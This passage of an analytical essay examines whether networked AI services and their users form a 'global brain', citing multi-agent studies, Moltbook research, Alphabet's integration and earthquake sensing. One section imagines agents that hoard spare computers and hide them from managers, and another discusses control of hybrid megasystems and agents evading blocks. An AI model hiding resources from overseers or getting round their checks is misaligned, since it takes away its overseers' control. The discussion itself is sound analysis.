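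Size is a bigger obstacle. The number of components grows so fast with the number of sources that the full calculation becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, and a global brain would have billions. Researchers can analyse pairs or triples instead, but then they miss any synergy that needs more members. They also have to choose the parts, the outcome and the time span, and each choice could give a different result. Alphabet's parts, for example, might be its services, data centres or users, and the outcome might be correct answers or advertising revenue.

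Even a perfect measurement of synergy wouldn't establish that a network was intelligent, since a stair light is as synergistic as any system with two switches can be. Riedl and Rosas hold that an emergent system must have synergy about a relevant outcome. Schneider's weak emergence depends instead on whether the behaviour of the whole is unexpected. An electrician would expect the stair light's behaviour, but the light is still synergistic. Synergy is arguably the better test for Schneider's purposes, because it doesn't vary with the observer's expertise.

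Riedl and Rosas cite studies that found that redundancy dominates in the human brain's main areas for sensing and movement, while synergy is concentrated in networks linked to higher thought. Studies they cite found a similar pattern in large language models, where the middle layers are the most synergistic. Disabling the synergistic components harms performance on complex tasks far more than disabling redundant ones. The pattern is absent before training. So a single trained model already has some of the integration that a network of services would have to achieve between its members.

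Redundancy makes a system robust because one part can fail without much loss. Synergy gets more out of the same number of parts, but the failure of a single part can destroy the synergy. Thousands of phones on the same road give the map service largely redundant readings, so it can easily do without the commuter's. If a global brain resembled a real one in this respect, each of its sensors would be fairly easy to replace.

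### When more agents help and when they don't

Experiments can test whether a team outperforms its members. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results without comparing them. *Centralised* teams had a coordinating agent that assigned the work and checked it. In *decentralised* teams, the agents debated as equals. *Hybrid* teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents.

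| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

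Across all 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the results differed greatly between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings and a third the effects on its operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The planning tasks were mostly short sequences of steps, each dependent on the one before. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team gave one agent the job of looking up the recipe, which took no time, and another the job of checking supplies that every agent could already see. The team then used much of its budget on messages.

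Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will exceed that rate on more of today's tasks, although harder tasks may take their place.

The study is less damaging to the idea of a global brain than the average suggests. It tested small teams whose members were copies of one model, so they started with the same knowledge, and two of the six task sets had only 20 problems each. More importantly, Kim and colleagues tested whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of computing among several agents, whereas a growing network adds computers and sources of information. For example, Alphabet's map service has data that its translation service lacks. Still, the results show that adding agents does not always make a system more capable. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When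 Agents Serve Users?* (2026) adds that earlier rules for scaling up agents came from tests without a user, and concludes that anyone who builds a team of agents to serve users has to show that the team is worth having.

A team can also score well without forming a whole, for instance if its members divide up unrelated jobs. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to detect whether a group had formed a whole. Ten agents each proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many agents were in the group. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all reacted in the same way, the total would keep swinging above and below the target, so they had to find different roles without talking.

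Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona with its own occupation and personality, and 200 in which the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might do. He found synergy in all three versions, meaning that two agents' current guesses together helped predict their next guesses in a way that neither did alone. But only the groups told to think about the others settled into stable coordination. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that the agents need redundancy to stay aligned on the same goal and synergy to make different contributions to it.

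The evidence has some weak points. In one of Riedl's tests, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the usual statistical threshold, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The case for synergy therefore depends on the pooled results, which were very strong and held up under several other methods. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three versions. In earlier trials with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

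Riedl doesn't claim that a group beats a single agent in this experiment, and it would be surprising if one did. An agent that controlled the total could halve the range of possible targets after each answer, so most of the difficulty comes from dividing the task among ten agents. The experiment shows that separate agents can coordinate and that researchers can measure their coordination. A network might coordinate very well and still be less capable than one of its members working alone.

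### Groups of people, and people with AI

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this by a general factor of intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that groups have a similar factor. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and making moral judgements together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. This *collective intelligence factor* was only weakly related to the members' intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation.

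Other psychologists disputed this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people in 2017 and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and questioned whether a general group factor existed. A 2021 meta-analysis by Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. It supported the factor and found that how a group worked together predicted the factor better than the members' individual skill did. The meta-analysis had much more evidence than the original study, but some of the same researchers worked on both, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

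If the factor is real, a group can have an ability that is hard to infer from its individual members. But that ability would belong to a few people who talk to one another and work on the same problem. Billions of users who never meet are a different case, and the importance of good collaboration suggests that simply adding more users wouldn't help.

A person working with a chatbot is closer to what Schneider has in mind. Riedl and Rosas reinterpret an experiment by Riedl and Ben Weidmann that compared people's answers alone with their answers with an AI's help. On the hardest questions, people went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with the AI 31% to 38% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% on the easiest. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. People who were good at working out what others think benefited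 more from the AI, though they did no better alone.

This is evidence of synergy between a person and an AI, but by a generous standard. Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy even if the AI only reminds someone of a fact she already knew, because she wouldn't have produced the answer without the reminder. They also find that the person learned when to delegate, when to question the AI and how far to trust it, while the AI made no comparable adjustment to her. The person in such a pair mostly judges and directs, which isn't much like what a sense organ does.

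### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and provided a test on a much larger scale. It works like Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote, while their human owners configure them and mostly watch. If connecting many language models were enough to produce a collective intelligence, some sign of it might have appeared there.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, in which 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. The network resembled a human one in its overall structure. On average, fewer than three steps separated any two connected agents, and a small minority wrote most of the content. But 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the other had ever replied to it only about 20% of the time, compared with 30% to 70% on some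 human networks. Exact copies made up 34.1% of all messages. Half of the posts that received a comment got the first one within 24 seconds, but the agents seldom went on to have a conversation.

Holtz points out that short paths between members are poor evidence of a collective mind, because many networks have them without any social exchange. His own data come from Moltbook's chaotic launch, and spam and a few popular templates account for much of the copying. Later studies make it less likely that the launch explains all of his findings. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, collected up to the end of July, with Reddit at a similar stage in 2008. Moltbook's exchanges were still mostly one-way, while Reddit's users more often replied to each other and built chains of discussion. Moltbook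 had more comments per post than Reddit, but only about a quarter of its active agents had ever written a comment, compared with about 41% of Reddit's users.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found the same weakness in groups of three. Nearly every pattern of connection among three agents, including those with replies in both directions, was rarer than expected by chance for a network of that kind. Attention was also very unequal, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of all upvotes, according to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

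The most relevant result for stigmergy comes from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which measured whether agents changed what they wrote after feedback or contact with others. The agents adjusted very little, a result the paper describes as "interaction without influence". What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model and initial instructions rather than on the other agents. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents sometimes referred to influential members who did not exist. By the check that dissolvence suggests, these agents were hardly integrated at all, because they would have behaved in much the same way without one another.

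Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, object that comparing agents with people isn't very useful, because agents have different motives and ways of communicating. The objection has some force, because agents might pool information without long conversations, as buyers and sellers do through prices.

It doesn't apply to *Superminds Test* (2026), which compares the agents with an AI model instead of with people. A probing agent posted on Moltbook to test whether the community could solve problems together. The group's answers were correct far less often than those of a single model of the kind that made up the network, and most comments were superficial or irrelevant.

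Moltbook still differs from a global brain in important ways. Its agents had no common task and didn't have to read or build on one another's posts. People mostly stayed out of the conversation, whereas Schneider counts them among the components. A company integrating its services would design them to pass useful information to one another. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against the idea that a collective intelligence will form by itself once enough agents share a network than against the idea that somebody could build one on purpose.

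### Three readings

Researchers draw different conclusions about what linked AI systems could become. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills. No single agent would have all the necessary abilities, but the group could cover them by handing work to one another. In a legal dispute, for example, one agent might read the contracts, another search past cases, and a third draft the letters.

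The financial tasks in the study by Kim and colleagues fit this picture because the work split easily into separate parts, but the planning tasks count against it because dividing them worsened the results. A patchwork also needs at least one member with each required ability, and for now people could provide the abilities that the agents lack, such as reliably interpreting a photograph.

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in 2026 that intelligence has always been social and that people are wrong to imagine a superintelligence as one enormous mind. They point to reasoning models, which appear to solve hard problems partly by generating a debate between different points of view. They expect future intelligence to grow out of mixed groups of people and AI systems. In such groups, people would take part in arguments and decisions as well as report what they see.

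Riedl's results and the research on human groups support this view's emphasis on how members work together, while Moltbook shows that a crowd of agents doesn't automatically become a working society. But the view sets a low standard for intelligence. If any productive social arrangement is an intelligence, an economy is one too, and people have been parts of a global brain for centuries.

Evans also proposed a different view in a 2025 *Science* paper with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and Cosma Shalizi. They compare large AI models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, technologies that let people use what others have learned. A market price condenses the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers, and a language model condenses a vast body of text. Neither has to be a mind. On this reading, the commuter's photograph of the underpass goes into a common store, and the next driver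 who consults it learns about the flood. No larger mind perceives the flood through the commuter.

This account suits a chatbot that summarises what people have written. It suits an AI agent less well, because an agent can notice that a train is late and book another, which a library can't do. A defender could reply that markets also produce outcomes no participant planned, yet are still social technologies. But an agent that chooses its steps to reach a goal is closer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence than any market is, even if people supplied everything it knows.

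An experiment on a real network could help decide between these readings. Researchers have already disabled parts of language models to see which abilities get worse, and a company could run a similar test by temporarily cutting the links between its services. If search, maps and translation worked almost as well alone, they would be a bundle of separate tools. If the company's systems could no longer handle a wide range of problems, the case for a single intelligence would be much stronger. The company could then restore the links and withhold what users contribute, one kind at a time. If performance fell only when their reports of events were withheld, users had been serving mainly as sensors. If it also fell without their corrections and decisions, they had been doing some of the network's thinking.

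## One network or several, and who sets its goals

People could become parts of one global system, of several rival systems, or of a loose network that nobody owns. Whoever sets a network's goals has a large say in what it uses people for. An advertising company has reasons to keep a commuter watching her screen, while a flood-warning agency would mainly want her reports of flooding.

### How one company's services become a megasystem

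Google's search, mail and map services began as separate products. A single Google account let the company connect what someone searches for with where they go. One family of AI models, Gemini, now works in many of the products, so an improvement to the model can reach all of them. When phones on a road slow down, the map service reroutes other drivers, which changes the traffic again. Alphabet's managers set the goals for the whole system.

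It is mostly for selling advertisements. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) puts Alphabet's advertising revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $82.0 billion, or 64% of the company's total.

Schneider expects the profit motive to keep driving integration. Customers like a phone that unlocks the car and finds it in a car park, and connecting such different services takes increasingly general AI. She also thinks people can't easily opt out. The commuter has to use Google Docs for work if her office edits its documents there. Schneider's other example, that Gmail makes it hard to attach a file that isn't already in Google's cloud, is weaker because Gmail accepts ordinary files from a computer and diverts only large ones to Google's storage service.

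Schneider put Google's share of search engine activity at about 92%. That figure leaves out the questions people now ask chatbots, where Google has also grown. In October 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the Gemini app had reached a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports that the company is merging its AI answers and ordinary search into one service, which handles over 50 billion visual searches a month.

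Google also uses its models to build its services. Pichai said that the Chrome, advertising and search teams had used Gemini 4 Argon, a recent model, to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. He was speaking to investors, and more code doesn't always mean better products, but Schneider's list of Alphabet's integrated features doesn't mention this feedback loop.

### Systems with several owners, and secret ones

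Schneider uses *hybrid megasystem* for a larger system that forms when AI services with different owners interact. Suppose the commuter asks OpenAI's assistant to get her to a meeting despite the flood. The assistant looks up the meeting in her Google calendar and asks the railway's AI agent to change her ticket. The railway's agent then arranges the payment with her bank's agent. Systems belonging to four organisations have solved the problem together, but no organisation supervised the whole process.

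Some rivals have closer ties. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on Gemini. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini. That tie is looser because owning shares gives Alphabet an interest in Anthropic's success without connecting Claude to Google's services.

Schneider's *shadow megasystems* are secret. A government might combine data from public AI services with its own sensors and supercomputers, and outsiders wouldn't know what the resulting system could do. There is a precedent for a state collecting data from several companies' services at once. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others. But PRISM doesn't show that any state has turned such data into one integrated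 intelligence.

If a shadow system only listened, the commuter would be close to a pure sensor for it, but not a d-node.

### What draws the networks together

Hybrid systems are much easier to build when everyone's software follows the same rules. If five assistants must each work with five services, developers may need to write 25 separate connections. With a common standard, each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of ten.

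The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard of this kind for connecting agents to tools and data. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes a companion standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), for connecting agents to one another. An agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, agrees on a format and hands over a task. In the example above, the commuter's assistant would use MCP to read her calendar and A2A to deal with the railway.

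Both protocols have spread quickly. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it. The two protocols now belong to the same non-profit body, which had 305 member organisations by October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). Its members include the Chinese company Ant Group and a US government standards institute.

In early 2026, Claude alone was making more than 1.2 billion tool calls a month through MCP-compatible connections, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない*, a Japanese report on a talk by MCP co-inventor David Soria Parra. He described an extension that would let an agent assign a job lasting weeks or months and collect the result at the end. Links between companies' agents could then last much longer than a single request.

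A common protocol doesn't merge the networks that use it. Gmail and Outlook users can email each other because both services follow the same standards, but Google and Microsoft run separate mail systems.

Rival AI companies also rent the same computers. Xinhua reports that Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion for the quarter, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. This sharing means that one failure can disrupt many services. When part of Amazon's cloud failed that month, apps including Snapchat and Signal stopped working. But companies don't pool their data or goals just by renting space in the same data centre.

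Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, are a stronger force. Every extra phone improves a map's traffic estimates, and better estimates attract more drivers. This favours one dominant map, but it gives nobody a reason to merge the map with a bank. People can also use several competing services at once, as many do with chatbots.

### What keeps them apart

Companies want to connect to their rivals' services without giving away what makes their own valuable. In November 2026, Google opened Gmail, its calendar and other office services to outside agents through MCP (Google, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Two Google executives, Thota and Calder, count 4 billion users and 13 million organisations on these services in *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (2026). If every user were a different person, that would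 be about half of humanity.

Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes strict conditions on the new access. From 1 February 2027, Google will require outside agents to connect through channels it manages. Each agent must identify itself as one and get the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email. Its maker may not store raw data permanently or train models on it. So the commuter's assistant can read her calendar to change her ticket, but its maker can't use the calendar to improve its model. The two companies' systems can act together even though much of what they learn stays separate.

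Competition law can make a single company's megasystem less integrated, but it can also create new links between companies. Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Alphabet to get users' consent before combining their personal data across its main services. In September 2025, a US court ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

The widest gap is between American and Chinese systems. Google doesn't offer its search engine in mainland China. Chinese law requires companies that handle large amounts of personal data to store it in the country, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. *Ungovernable By Definition*, an essay on Substack, compares three platforms for AI agents that OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched in September 2026. All three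 use MCP, but they run on different processors, use different models and follow different rules on where data may be stored. Huawei's platform runs on the company's own Ascend chips. The essay also describes Huawei's use of MCP and A2A, which Western companies developed, so it overstates the separation when it claims that no part of Huawei's system originated with a Western company.

American companies use Chinese models that anyone can download, such as Alibaba's Qwen. But a downloaded copy can run without any link to its maker, so it spreads the model's abilities without connecting the American and Chinese networks.

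| What they share | Services of one company | Rival American companies | American and Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Yes | Increasingly | Increasingly |
| Data centres and chips | Yes | Often | To a limited degree |
| Users' data | Widely, within legal limits | For particular tasks, with permission | Very little |
| AI models | Yes | Sometimes, under contract | Mostly as downloaded copies |
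| Central goals | Yes | No | No |

In late 2026, the evidence suggests that there are several megasystems with growing links between them. This is compatible with the global brain premise, which requires only one suitable system. But "global" has to mean "very widespread", because a network built around Alphabet would exclude most people in China.

### Leashed and autonomous systems

A hybrid megasystem could easily be neither leashed (controlled by an organisation) nor autonomous (with goals of its own). In the example of the changed train ticket, no organisation controlled the whole process, and its only goal came from the commuter. However large such a mesh became, it wouldn't be a global brain by Schneider's definition until it developed its own goals or somebody took charge of it. The Agentic AI Foundation isn't in charge in this sense, because it looks after the protocols but doesn't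 decide what anyone's agents use them for.

Control also comes in degrees. Alphabet's managers can set a video service to increase viewing time, and can shut it down, without knowing why it showed the commuter a particular clip. They still control the service's goal, but no longer the details of how it pursues that goal. A network that a company or government tightly controls may also be entirely beyond the control of the people connected to it, so a "leashed" network isn't necessarily safe. Schneider likewise warns that a leashed system is dangerous in the wrong hands.

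She thinks a leashed system could become autonomous if some of its parts were misaligned, or if its abilities changed suddenly as it grew. Suppose a company tells a network of agents to keep its data centres running no matter what. Spare computers help with almost any emergency, so the agents start to reserve them, and later hide some from the managers who would take them back. The managers still set the official goal, but the network now also pursues a goal they didn't choose, which is to hold on to spare computers.

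### The megasystem control problem

In 2023, Schneider and Kyle Kilian described the *megasystem control problem*, which differs from the classic AI control problem that a single superintelligence might outwit its builders. Different organisations design the parts of a hybrid megasystem, often to compete with one another, and some users try to subvert those parts. Even if each company aligns its own product well, the products may together do something that nobody intended. Schneider compares testing one chatbot at a time with studying a single bird to explain a flock. She concludes that no company or government has the capacity or the authority to control a hybrid megasystem.

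Her main evidence is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran in 2019. Over hundreds of millions of rounds, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Nobody had programmed these tricks. But one company built both teams, chose their rewards and could stop the game at any time, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems with many owners.

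Much simpler programs provide a better test. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book passes $20 million after 52 rounds. The real price reached about $23.7 million before someone noticed. Both programs did what their owners had asked, and the absurd price came from how they interacted, as the megasystem control problem predicts. Neither owner alone could decide how the pair behaved, but either could have prevented the runaway price by setting a maximum.

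The same was true on a larger scale on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. An automated sale of an unusually large number of contracts had set off other firms' trading programs. The Chicago exchange that listed the contracts paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The exchange could do this because it controlled the market the programs traded in, even though it didn't own them or understand their strategies.

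Google's new rules similarly put checks at the point where other companies' agents reach its services. Help Net Security reports that administrators will be able to review what an agent has done and cut off its access. This weakens Schneider's conclusion without refuting it. A company or a regulator can limit a hybrid system without aligning all of its parts, but Google can check only the traffic that passes through its own services, and a harmful plan might consist of steps that each look harmless. A capable agent might also try to get around a block, which the pricing programs did not do.

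In an interview with Big Think, Schneider said that losing control of a megasystem is "far more plausible" than a single AI going rogue. She is probably right if losing control means an outcome that none of the owners wanted, because even simple programs have produced such outcomes. But if it means that people can't regain control, the textbook and share index cases are evidence against her claim, since people stopped the trouble in both.

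### Where a network ends

Controlling a network is harder if nobody can say what belongs to it. Schneider points out that several AI networks can use the same app for different purposes, so their parts overlap. Some members may also be secret. Even an expert might not be able to tell where a network begins and ends, and a connected person may not know how many global brains she belongs to.

Better records could reduce some of this uncertainty. For example, Google's rule that agents must identify themselves will help administrators see which outside systems have read a company's files. But even with a complete map of every connection, someone would still have to decide how strong a link must be to make two services part of one network.

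Suppose the commuter uses a map, a search engine, a chatbot and a railway's agent. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, the map and the search engine are linked with a strength of 0.9, the search engine and the chatbot with 0.5, and the chatbot and the railway's agent with 0.2. There are no other links.

| Minimum strength that counts | Resulting networks | How many she belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Map and search engine; chatbot; railway's agent | 3 |
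| 0.4 | Map, search engine and chatbot; railway's agent | 2 |
| 0.1 | All four together | 1 |

All three answers rest on the same facts. Schneider treats the boundary mainly as something people can't discover, but without a minimum strength there may be no exact boundary to find. Her argument can still hold, since people live in cities even though cities have vague boundaries too. But a claim about "the" network someone belongs to needs a stated standard.

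The number of networks affects people's bargaining power. If several rival systems collect reports about the flooded underpass, the commuter can choose the one that pays her or protects her privacy. She has much less room to refuse to report if a single system provides her maps, messages and work.

### The largest nodes

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected individual people to have little influence in a global brain. In his undated slide *Creation of a Global Brain*, he predicts that people, machines and the internet will form a global brain, and that people will build superintelligent machines within about a century. In *Large Machines in the Global Brain*, he adds that the largest nodes must ultimately be machines, whose size will give them a strong influence on the global brain's values. He thinks people are right to fear such power, because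 they have long struggled for broad individual influence over the values of their societies.

The slide doesn't explain why the largest nodes must be machines. The obvious reason is that a company can keep adding computers to a data centre, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain.

Suppose influence were proportional to size, and each of 8 billion people counted as one unit. Ten machines of a billion units each would have 56% of the influence, and people would have the other 44%. If the machines grew a hundredfold, people's share would fall below 1%. Even before that growth, each machine would have a billion times as much influence as any one person, and people could use their 44% together only if they first agreed among themselves.

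But influence doesn't have to depend on size. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, roughly 0.3% of the human brain, yet it helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature. In a leashed network, a few managers can likewise set the goals of machines with far more computing power than they have. Hibbard's large machines would then mostly increase their owners' influence, and the commuter would still have very little. If voters or users had a real say in the goals, people could be tiny nodes and still direct the whole network, a very different role from sensing for it. An autonomous network would have its own goals, and people could influence them only to the extent that the network allowed it or they could still force it to change.

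## How information from people reaches AI systems

The commuter's photograph of the flooded underpass is a report, because she noticed the flood and chose to tell people about it. She also gives AI services information without meaning to. When she skips two videos and watches a third, she gives a recommendation system evidence about her taste. Her phone also sends its location while it is in her bag.

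AI systems also get information from people through paid work. Companies pay people to wear cameras on the job, and a few websites let AI agents hire people to run errands.

| Channel | What the person does | What reaches the system |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and prompts | Puts something she has noticed or wants into words or pictures | A statement, photograph, question or correction |
| Traces of behaviour | Clicks, watches, buys or drives for her own reasons | A record of her choices |
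| Carried devices | Keeps a phone charged and takes it along | The phone's measurements |
| Worn cameras | Does a job or chore while recording it | Film of her hands and surroundings |
| Ordered errands | Goes somewhere and does what a listing asks | A result, usually with photographs or other proof |

A prompt to a chatbot belongs with reports because someone composes it, but it may contain no observation. When the commuter asks whether her employer owes her for the lost hour, she mostly conveys that she wants to know something. If she writes that the underpass is flooded and asks for another way home, her prompt also contains an observation. Traces differ from reports because people leave them without trying to send a message, as visitors did when they trained Heylighen and Bollen's word network by clicking from word to word.

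### Earthquakes

Two systems have used the public to detect earthquakes. One analyzed what people wrote, so it depended on them to notice the shaking and report it. The other used the motion sensors in people's phones, which can detect shaking even when the owners don't notice it.

*Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo, 2010) treats each Twitter user as a sensor that sometimes fails, since a user may be asleep, busy or offline during an earthquake. Its system, Toretter, searched Twitter every three seconds for Japanese posts containing the words for "earthquake" or "shaking". Many results were irrelevant, such as posts about an earthquake conference or the previous day's tremor, so a program trained on examples picked out the posts about shaking in progress. For posts containing "earthquake", the program needed only the post's length and the word's position, probably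 because startled people write very little.

About 35% of the posts that the program accepted were still false alarms, so Toretter combined several. If the errors are independent, the chance that *n* accepted posts are all false is 0.35ⁿ. In its simplest form, the estimated probability of an earthquake is therefore

1 − 0.35ⁿ

One post gives 65%, two give 88% and three give 96%, just above the 95% at which Toretter declared an earthquake.

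The calculation fails if people repeat a rumour instead of reporting what they observed themselves, because the extra posts then add no evidence. Sakaki and colleagues checked for this by looking for users who posted soon after someone they followed. News of earthquakes and typhoons hardly spread this way, while news of a Nintendo game did.

In the two months from August 2009, Toretter detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that were strong enough for most people indoors to feel. Toretter sent warning emails 19 seconds after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck Chiba. Most emails went out within a minute, while the Japan Meteorological Agency's broadcast announcements took six minutes on average. But the agency also ran an early-warning service that detected an earthquake's first waves directly, so this comparison overstates Toretter's speed advantage. Toretter was also bad at locating earthquakes.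 Its best method missed the centre by about three degrees of latitude and longitude on average, or roughly 300 km, and it was especially inaccurate for earthquakes under the sea, where nobody was posting.

A person who posts "earthquake!" both senses and interprets. She feels the floor move and decides that the cause is an earthquake rather than a passing lorry. Some users are unsure and ask on Twitter instead. She is a u-node for Toretter unless she has signed up for its emails. But Twitter shows her replies and other posts, so a single message can make her a u-node in one system and a d-node in another.

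Google's earthquake alert system collects data from people's phones without relying on their judgement. Stogaitis (2025) explains in *Android Earthquake Alerts* that it uses the accelerometer, the sensor that lets a phone rotate its screen when turned sideways. When a phone that is lying still detects an earthquake's fast first wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to a server. Phones also shake for other reasons, so the server compares signals from many phones before estimating the earthquake's position and magnitude. It then sends alerts, ideally before the slower and more damaging wave arrives.

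A phone has to be still to detect an earthquake, so its owner helps most by putting it down. The phone is the sensor, and the owner, who only carries it from place to place, may be asleep across the room when it detects the earthquake.

The phones work on a much larger scale than Toretter did. By July 2025, the system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes and sent 790 million alerts. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 312 detections a month over three years, with alerts in 98 countries. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phones detected a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025 after 5.31 seconds. People in areas of weak shaking had a median warning of 56 seconds, but those near the source had less.

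Despite its many sensors, Google's Android earthquake detection system seriously underestimated two powerful earthquakes in Turkey in 2023, as Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) points out. Google has since improved its methods, and Stogaitis puts the typical error of the initial magnitude estimate at 0.25, half what it was three years earlier.

Few owners volunteered for this role. The system is on by default in most Android phones, according to Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025), though owners can turn the alerts off. People who receive an alert can also answer a short survey, where they report opinions that an accelerometer cannot measure. More than 1.5 million people have responded, and 85% of them called the alerts very helpful.

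A phone owner who drops to the floor after an earthquake alert is a d-node, but her reaction doesn't make the phone better at detecting earthquakes. Of the two people, only the Twitter user who felt the earthquake sensed anything for the system. Yet by Schneider's test, the phone owner has a stronger claim to be part of Google's network than the Twitter user has to be part of Toretter.

### Pokémon Go and the delivery robots

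The phone game Pokémon Go shows cartoon creatures in real streets through the phone's camera. It has also rewarded players for scanning landmarks, a feature introduced in 2020, according to the website of the radio station Fuego 102.9. A player might walk around a statue and film it from several sides. Other players film it on other days, so the scans cover many angles and kinds of light and weather.

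Fortune (2026) puts the total at 30 billion images. They went into the positioning technology of Niantic Spatial, a company formed when the game's maker split in 2025. Its software builds three-dimensional models of places. The positioning system matches features in a new picture of a street to its model and calculates where the camera was.

In March 2026, Niantic Spatial (2026) announced that Coco Robotics' delivery robots would use this system. Tall buildings block and reflect satellite signals, so satellite positioning can fail where a robot has to find a particular door. Coco has about 1,000 robots. The system is only one part of the navigation in Coco's newest model, according to TechRepublic's *Delivery Robots Hit Streets Backed by Niantic's Pokémon GO-Era Mapping* (2026). Niantic Spatial also says its system accepts many kinds of data and works in places nobody has scanned in advance,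 so it doesn't depend on players' images everywhere.

The player aimed her phone's camera, which did the sensing. While she played, she was a d-node in the game, which influenced where she pointed the camera by offering her a reward. This is quite close to the way a brain steers an eye. But the robot gets its current view of the street from its own camera, not from her phone, and she may have deleted the game years ago.

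People disagree about whether the players consented. Popular Science ran the headline *'Pokémon Go' players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images*. Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities* gives the company's reply that scanning was always optional, and adds that players knew their scans would help to develop new technology. Both accounts can be true, because someone could agree to help develop "new technology" in 2020 without expecting it to include delivery robots. Niantic announced its plan for a navigation model only in 2024.

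### People for hire

An AI agent could, in principle, pay someone to go and see whether an underpass is flooded. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to arrange such tasks. According to RentAHuman, a customer or an agent describes the task, the place and the proof required, then picks a person. The site holds the payment until the customer approves the evidence. Agents can connect to it through MCP, the protocol that also links them to calendars and other tools.

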